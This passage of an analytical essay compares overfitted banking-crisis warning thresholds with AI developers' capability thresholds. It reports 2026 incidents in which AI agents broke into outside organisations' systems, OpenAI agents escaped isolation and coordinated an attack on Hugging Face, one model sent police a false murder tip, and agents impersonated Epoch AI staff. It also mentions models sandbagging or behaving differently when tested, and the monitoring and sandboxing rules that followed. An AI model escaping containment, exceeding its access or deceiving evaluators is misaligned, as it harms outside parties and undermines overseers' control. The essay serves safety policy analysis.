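|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.99 | −0.81 |
| Threshold preset at 1 − μ | −0.40 | −0.16 | −0.79 | −1.11 |
| Weighted logit, cut-off 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.78 | −1.07 |

Every score is negative, so a policymaker would have done better by either always or never raising the alarm. Sarlin and von Schweinitz blame the high frequency of crises in the test period. Pre-crisis quarters made up 19 percent of the estimation data but 47 percent of the test data (164 of 351 quarters). The fitted threshold did best at μ = 0.5 and 0.95, and the alternatives did better at 0.2 and 0.8.

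Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider 0.8 the most realistic value. At that value, the model with the fitted threshold raised the alarm in 63 percent of pre-crisis quarters and 71 percent of calm ones. With the preset threshold, the figures were 71 and 78 percent. The model could not distinguish pre-crisis quarters from calm ones with either threshold. The preset threshold produced 27 more alarms, of which 13 were correct, about as many as expected by chance. It scored better because it led to more alarms at a time when crises were unusually common. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how to set a threshold for a model that works.

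The 2017 version used a two-year warning window and a test period that ended in mid-2007. For μ of 0.7 or more, average usefulness was 0.03 higher with the preset threshold than with the fitted one, and 0.1 higher with the weighted logit. The preset threshold also did much better in the currency-crisis model for most values of μ. In the later version, the fitted threshold did better in that model over a larger range of preferences. In the abstract of the journal version, Sarlin and von Schweinitz claim only "similar or better" out-of-sample performance, which fits the evidence. The stronger argument for a preset threshold is that a policymaker can explain it and that it stays fixed.

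### A fixed cut-off on uncertain probabilities

A preset threshold works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of the quarters with an estimated probability of 20 percent precede a crisis. If a model's probabilities are all too low, a fitted threshold will be lower too and make up for the error, but a preset threshold will stay the same. Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that clustered crises could bias the probabilities, and that this is a bigger problem for a preset threshold than for the alternatives.

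Their own test period shows how large the error can be. The share of pre-crisis quarters rose from 19 to 47 percent after 2005. If the indicators behaved the same way before these crises as before earlier ones, an estimated probability of 20 percent would have meant a true probability of about 48 percent. To act at a true probability of 20 percent, the policymaker would have had to set her cut-off at about 6 percent. Nobody could have known this in 2005, and the fitted thresholds did not correct for it.

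Even without such a change, a small number of crises makes the level of the probabilities uncertain. With 22 independent crises, the 95 percent range for how often crises occur runs from about a third below the estimate to about a half above it. If the model is otherwise perfect, the true probability behind an estimate of 20 percent could be anywhere from 14 to 28 percent. With eight independent crises, that range widens to 11 to 33 percent. Checking the calibration directly would take even more data. To confirm a figure of 20 percent to within 5 percentage points, an economist would need about 250 independent cases with that estimate, including about 50 crises.

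Even if the cut-off on the probability is fixed, the threshold on the indicator can still move. Suppose a logit has one indicator, the credit gap, and the log odds of a crisis are −3 plus 0.1 for each point of the gap. A probability of 20 percent then corresponds to a gap of 16 points. If new crises raise the intercept to −2.7, the same probability corresponds to a gap of 13 points. A country with a gap of 15 points goes from safe to at risk although nothing there has changed. Sarlin and von Schweinitz accept such changes because new crises provide information about the risk. Their method removes the additional movement that comes from searching for the best threshold, but the coefficients still depend on the same few crises.

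The choice of the preference parameter μ can also fit the threshold to past crises. An economist who finds that a threshold of 28 percent fits best can announce that μ is 0.72 and describe the threshold as preset. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that researchers often choose a μ close to the share of calm periods, which is around 80 percent in most samples. The threshold, 1 − μ, is then close to the share of pre-crisis periods, so it still comes from the crisis record.

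To avoid this, policymakers would have to state μ before anyone estimates the model, and justify it by the costs of a crisis and of unnecessary regulation. They would still need data from past crises to estimate what a crisis costs. But an error in that estimate wouldn't make the threshold look more accurate than it is, because nobody would have chosen the threshold for its score.

### Rewarding stable credit gaps

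Economists who prefer to keep fitting the threshold can add a criterion that does not depend on crises. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021) does this for the credit gap, which depends on how smooth economists make the long-run trend. With some methods, the estimated trend for a given year changes as later data come in, so a gap that looked dangerous in 2005 may look harmless when economists recalculate it in 2018.

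They measured robustness, R, by comparing the gap as estimated at the time with the gap estimated from the full record:

R = 1 − (sum of absolute differences) / (2 × sum of absolute full-record gaps).

If the real-time estimates are off by half the size of the gap on average, R is 0.75. Beltran and colleagues then chose the threshold and the smoothness of the trend together to minimise

w(1 − R) + (1 − w)[μm + (1 − μ)f],

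where m is the share of crises missed, f is the false-alarm rate and w is the weight on robustness. They also required the alarm to catch at least two thirds of past crises. Every quarter in every country contributes to R, so the choice of trend no longer depends only on the crises.

They fitted the alarms to advanced economies on data up to 2004 and used them to predict which of 21 countries would have a banking crisis in 2007–08. Fourteen did. The table gives the average of μm + (1 − μ)f over a range of preferences, so lower is better, for the three methods of estimating the trend that later data can change:

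| Method of estimating the trend | Threshold fitted, smoothness fixed | Both fitted | Both fitted, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian time-series model | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hamilton filter | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The preference for robustness improved forecasts with the first two methods but worsened them with the Hamilton filter. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the usual choice for credit gaps, fitting the smoothness as well as the threshold made forecasts worse, and adding the robustness term more than made up for this. But leaving the smoothness at its conventional value produced most of the same improvement, and all of it for the Bayesian model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the search for parameter values.

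The alarms were not very useful in any version. A policy of always or never raising the alarm, whichever gave the lower loss, would have had an average loss of about 0.33. The robust Hodrick–Prescott version beat that policy only at μ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.46 against 0.50. Without the robustness term the loss was 0.57. Catching three more of the 14 crises, which all belonged to one global wave, would reduce the loss by the same 0.11.

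Beltran and colleagues also argue that fitted thresholds can be stable. With μ at 0.5 and no weight on robustness, adding the data from 2005 to 2018 lowered the threshold for the Hodrick–Prescott filter only from 9.4 to 8.7 percentage points, although the number of crises doubled. But the threshold for the Hamilton filter fell from 12 to 7.6, and the one for a simple moving average rose from 1.7 to 8.7. A stable threshold doesn't guarantee good warnings. The Hodrick–Prescott threshold of 9.4 caught eight of the 14 crises and gave false alarms in five of the seven countries that had no crisis.

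### Averaging several models

Averaging reduces the risk that a warning depends on one model's accidental fit. If K models have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

times that of a single model. With 12 models and a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls by 26 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 10 percent. Adding more models barely helps after that, because the first term stays the same however many there are.

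Holopainen and Sarlin averaged 12 methods. In the recursive test on resampled data, the individual methods had a mean relative usefulness of 0.17, while the combined model scored 0.64. This is the largest improvement from any remedy in this section. But every model learned from the same few crises, and if the next crisis is so different that all the methods make the same error, averaging cannot cancel it.

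Economists can also average the inputs. *Constructing a composite indicator to assess cyclical systemic risks* (Koponen, 2024) combined several warning indicators used in Finland into one. The composite had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.2, meaning that its alarms were five times as frequent before crises as in calm times. *Measuring the credit gap* (Kishor and Nguyen, 2025) combined credit gaps based on different trend estimates, weighting each by how well it forecasts out-of-sample. Weights that reflect success on past crises can overfit, just as a threshold can. Equal weights avoid this problem, but the choice of which inputs to average can still be overfitted to past crises.

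### Waiting for clear evidence

Holopainen and Sarlin also tested whether an estimated probability differs significantly from the cut-off, so that a policymaker can ignore alarms that may be due to estimation error. This test is hard to pass when there are few crises. If the only uncertainty is how often crises occur, then with 22 independent crises a probability has to reach about 28 percent to be significantly above a 20 percent cut-off, and with eight it has to reach about 33 percent.

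The score of 0.80 that Beutel and colleagues' logit model reached under such a rule leaves out the 162 forecasts without a clear recommendation. A policymaker has to do something in those quarters too. The counts for the whole test period give these results at μ = 0.5:

| Rule | Pre-crisis quarters with an alarm | False-alarm rate | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 45 of 60 | 15% | 0.61 |
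| Alarm only if clearly above the threshold | 33 of 60 | 2% | 0.53 |
| Alarm unless clearly below it | 54 of 60 | 61% | 0.29 |

Both ways of handling the unclear cases did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. This is not surprising given how the preset threshold is derived. The expected losses from staying silent and from raising an alarm depend on the average crisis probability, not on how precisely it is known. If a country's crisis probability is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, the average is 25 percent, and a policymaker with a cut-off of 20 percent should raise the alarm. If she waits until the evidence is significant, she acts as if false alarms were worse than she said.

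The uncertainty does matter if she has a third option, such as sending inspectors to the banks before deciding. An inspection is most useful when the estimated probability is imprecise and close to the cut-off, because the findings could then change her decision.

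## On what evidence are AI capability thresholds set?

A policymaker who sets a cut-off for the probability of a crisis in advance still needs past crises to estimate that probability. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they base their capability thresholds on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how developers set these thresholds mainly by imagining how someone could use a model to cause great harm and working out which abilities the model would need.

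Economists can count the crises a warning threshold missed and the false alarms it raised, because they know which quarters preceded a crisis. Nobody can make the same count for an AI capability threshold, because a developer who restricts a model will usually never learn whether it would have caused a disaster. Developers can, however, measure the present state of their systems much more thoroughly than economists can measure an economy. They can run the same test on a model thousands of times, while economists cannot rerun the economy of 2006. Repeating a test makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

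Anthropic published the first framework built on capability thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so.

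### From a scenario to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. None of these requires that the harm has ever happened. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement met the criteria.

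OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. For cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. This wording comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

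In August 2026, OpenAI found in its own evaluations that Astra was a significant advance in cybersecurity and agentic coding (writing and running software with little supervision). It said the preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out that Astra was a Critical model. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI then paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

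OpenAI thus began to act before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. This resembles the rule of raising an alarm unless the estimated crisis probability is clearly below the cut-off. For banking crises, that rule produced too many false alarms to be worthwhile. It may suit OpenAI better if a false alarm would set its work back a few weeks while failing to raise a needed alarm could lead to attacks on hospitals or power grids. That argument depends on how much harm each error would do, but the August finding concerned what Astra could do in tests. It did not estimate how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

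### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its model assessments.

A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use an existing weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. In the policy's example, a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model meets the second threshold if it lets this team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

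These descriptions are specific about the attackers but leave a lot to judgment. Two biologists could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was "significant" or whether the model could replace a specialist. The second threshold compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the standard from rising as AI improves, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year.

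In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its policy sets no test score for either judgment. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its rules for them require company experts to assess the results of internal and external evaluations and any other relevant evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

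At the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users and security measures against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would extend these protections to more kinds of use. It also recommends that the whole industry make models secure enough to withstand well-resourced attackers at that point, but does not promise to achieve this alone.

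### Deriving the threshold from a tolerable risk

A scenario can show that a capability is dangerous without showing what level of it poses too much risk. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving that level from a risk threshold, a limit on the tolerable probability and severity of harm. Developers or, preferably, regulators would first set this limit. They would then model the steps from a capability to the harm to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

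Suppose, with invented figures, that society will tolerate an AI model raising the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by 1 in 10,000. Without the model, each group that attempts such an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The acceptable amount of help then depends on how many groups try:

| Groups trying each year | Yearly risk without the model | Tolerable rise in each group's chance of success |
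|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 500% |
| 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 1 in 500 | 5% |

Assuming there are 20 groups, the developer would set the capability threshold at the point where the model raises a group's chance of success by half. If there are actually 200, that threshold allows ten times the tolerable increase in risk. Testing the model can't show how many groups there are. Governments may have intelligence on the number, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, they know less than the companies about what the models can do.

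The chance that a group succeeds is just as hard to estimate. One way is to split an attack into stages, such as having the idea and then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the organism, and ask separate experts about each. Koessler and colleagues suggest this partly to make it harder for anyone to steer the combined estimate toward a convenient answer. However, the errors multiply. If each of five estimates is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the combined probability is typically off by a factor of about 12. If all five are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the combined probability is off by a factor of 243.

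Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to base decisions mainly on risk estimates, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. Past incidents provide little data, the harms are improbable but enormous, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates if a high one would stop a release. Model evaluations are considerably less uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then relying primarily on those thresholds.

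This makes it easier to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, but errors in the risk estimate still affect where the threshold is set, and they are harder to see there. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates should inform the threshold but not determine it, and that developers should also consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as several independent safeguards. A company could keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax if the capability is very beneficial or if it has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it weakens one of the paper's arguments for risk thresholds, that they stop companies from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable.

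The tolerable level of risk is also disputed. Other industries have explicit limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer's threshold could differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which industry's limit it copied.

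### What experts agree on

The largest collection of expert opinion on these questions is the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. They invited 379 experts, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. In September and October 2024, 166 of these experts rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings included these:

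| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities | 1.13 |
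| Capability thresholds should be based on threat models | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on studies of how much AI helps people | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| A risk threshold should work as a strict rule for decisions | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts thus preferred the main existing method, which uses threat models (descriptions of how harm could come about), to the method of Koessler et al. But they also agreed, with an average of 1.06, that the lack of agreed threat models makes it difficult to set capability thresholds.

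The experts were also clearer about who should set thresholds than about how. They gave panels including governments, companies, academics and affected people a rating of 1.08. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if it exceeds a capability threshold without adequate safeguards (0.83).

On some points, people from the private sector disagreed with the others. They were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). They were also less convinced that a company should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). However, all the private-sector averages in Schuett and colleagues' comparison are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they may be based on only 12 people.

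The survey shows what a selected group believed in late 2024, and agreement among experts is not evidence that a threshold is set at the right level. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. They also define a capability threshold to include the safeguards that go with the capability, citing the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, among others. Other people use the term for the capability alone.

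### How the wording has changed

Anthropic has most often revised its threshold for AI that does AI research. The fear is that such a system could speed up its own improvement so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone was prepared. Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

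On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of these levels. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new text described AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. This is a much stricter condition, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

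In July, Anthropic also clarified that a doubling in the pace of AI progress is measured against the earlier pace, rather than the pace without AI's help. Suppose progress is measured by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency. It has been growing ninefold a year and still is, but without AI's help it would now grow only threefold, because other sources of progress are contributing less. AI has then doubled the pace, since threefold growth would take two years to produce a ninefold increase. But the threshold has not been crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. Crossing it would take growth of about 81-fold a year, at least partly caused by automation. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall trend could well continue without accelerating. A model also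 crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The reasoning is coherent, but the effect is similar to that of economists refitting the crisis threshold. A model can be on one side of the line in June and on the other in July without changing. Economists can at least point to a new crisis as the reason for a new threshold, whereas Anthropic made these changes after discussing what its words should mean, while its own models were getting closer to the line. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report without specifying the threshold.

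Anthropic made its other revisions for different reasons. Its first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024, the company reduced this to a checkpoint that triggers further testing, because it no longer believed that the level of ability it had first considered required stronger safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

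OpenAI has also changed what it measures. In 2025, it moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its other policies. It also created a separate research category for several less understood dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Much of the document dated from 2023.

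### How wide a safety margin should be

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) limits developers' freedom in setting thresholds. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each large-scale danger, based at least partly on what the model can do. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments, changes in the risk and safeguards that work less well than expected. Developers should therefore act before a model's test results reach the level they consider dangerous.

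Economists can estimate part of such a margin from the data, as Beutel and colleagues did with their confidence bands, and a developer can calculate similar bands for test scores. But the margin also has to cover the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing, or that attackers get more capability out of the model than the testers did, and there is no standard formula for estimating that part.

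Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that its tests would give a warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In one domain, the company did not design its tests to establish this buffer, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models low. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

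Another problem is that more capable models may notice they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes. Running the same test more often would not correct the resulting error.

### Do written thresholds promise too much?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects that such frameworks imply unwarranted confidence. A written threshold suggests that its authors know which capabilities are dangerous, can recognise them in time and have safeguards that will suffice.

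The developers' own statements support much of this objection. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It also admitted that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The objection is less convincing as a reason to have no thresholds at all. A developer without thresholds would still have to decide whether to release each model, and outsiders would have even less basis for holding it accountable.

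Developers answer that uncertainty is the reason thresholds must be open to revision. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or set off an alarm far below the level that matters, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid for similar reasons. Since 2026, Anthropic's policy has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe enough, which lets them use better evidence as it appears. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

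A revision can also change what happens after a model crosses a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

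Critics consider this a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. GovAI is more favourable on balance, and thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

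Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. As a result, it postponed the start of training from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

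## Could AI thresholds be overfitted to a handful of incidents?

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems several times, usually during a security test. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they gave developers real events to learn from, in addition to imagined scenarios and test scores. Developers have since rewritten some of their rules to prevent similar incidents. They risk overfitting, as does an economist who fits a threshold to 22 banking crises, and they have fewer independent cases than the economist.

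### What zero or three incidents can show

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, each with the same small chance p of an incident, and sees no incidents. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate. After 1,000 tests without an incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without an incident, and even that rate may be too high for a company that runs agents in bulk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The experiments behind the attack involved tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On average, 30,000 agents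 would cause three incidents at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when each observation is a whole generation of models. After five generations without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance that a comparable sixth generation causes one is still 45 percent.

A few incidents don't make the estimated rate much more precise. If a company has seen three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. That is about one in 47,000, but the true rate could be from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

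The weakest point of these formulas is their assumption that the trials are comparable. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, and the Institute's share of runs with such action was about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's. The tasks, internet access and definitions of an incident differed, so an average of the two shares would not describe either set of runs.

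Even runs of the same test can differ in risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test its agents were taking when they attacked. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up in their discussions as a solved one. A thousand clean runs on solvable tasks would have revealed little about the danger of an attack.

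Models also change every few months. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. If a developer pools data from the two models, the resulting rate fits neither, but using only the newest model's data means starting again with a small sample.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of the incidents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, METR reports, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers this and other cases up to late October. Together with the companies' own reports, it gives the following picture:

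| Developer of the agents | Outside systems they entered | When | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, then a fourth incident | From January | July 30 and September |
| Google | Three companies | May | September 18 |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | July 21 |
| Meta | One company | Not stated | August 5 |

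Several less serious cases followed. OpenAI said in September that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes the latest case, which involved three events that month. During another company's alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

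Many of the cases are related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Anthropic says all four of its incidents happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Those incidents involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same company. Irregular was also running the tests in the Meta and Google cases, and its spokesperson said the Meta case involved the problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular's tests therefore account for about eight of the break-ins, and treating these as separate cases would be like counting each quarter before a banking crisis as a separate crisis.

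The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment by exploiting unknown software flaws. The dates suggest that the Medicare intrusion may be related, since it happened in the weeks when some OpenAI agents already had unintended internet access. The five rows of the table may therefore represent two or three independent causes.

The record of incidents also depends on who looked and when. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents within a day. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office noted that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months.

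Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which Muncaster (2026) reported on September 10 in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper inquiry. The burst of reports from July to October therefore reflects when companies looked, and is poor evidence that incidents were becoming more frequent.

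### Which rules changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should cut off internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, since the old ones wrongly said it had no access. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations until these practices were in place.

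OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors its models' written reasoning in more settings. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Most of these rules are precautions for running tests, but OpenAI also introduced a capability threshold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model "with GPT‑5.6 Sol capability or higher" is trained or evaluated with tools. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI seems to have set the threshold at the level of the model that caused the incident, just as the best-fitting threshold for a country with a single crisis is always the reading before that crisis.

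### A test of escalation rules

Governments also need rules for deciding which incidents deserve a wider response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested one set of rules on real cases. They started with 27 considerations from AI regulation and from fields such as public health and finance, and turned them into a flowchart with eight criteria. The three possible results are escalation to international coordination, an alert to share information, and no international response.

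Some events trigger escalation at once, even without confirmed harm. These include a model helping someone with a biological weapon, someone stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a developer losing control of a model. Other incidents trigger it only if they cause severe harm and spread across borders. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems may share.

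Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten documented incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian influence operations |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a dangerous user |

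They also varied the facts of each case to see when the result would change. Their main criticism of existing laws is that most triggers require confirmed harm and consider each incident separately. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Each image might count as moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. California's law on advanced AI sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so many serious incidents would fall below them.

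The study shows where rules can fail but not how often they do. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They did not apply the rules to a sample of ordinary events, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The study also lacks an independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. Even if all ten results were right, the true success rate could be as low as 69 percent.

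Two of the five escalations also depended heavily on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category, although the rules normally require this. Gomez and colleagues escalated them because of their total effect across categories. The two Russian operations overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of such cases.

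The assessment covered the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the break-ins came to light, so they can serve as new test cases, though no source reports using them this way. The Hugging Face attack would probably have triggered immediate escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Its models kept working on their assigned tasks, over a connection that its partner had left open by mistake, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that is a loss of control.

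### Three ways to overfit

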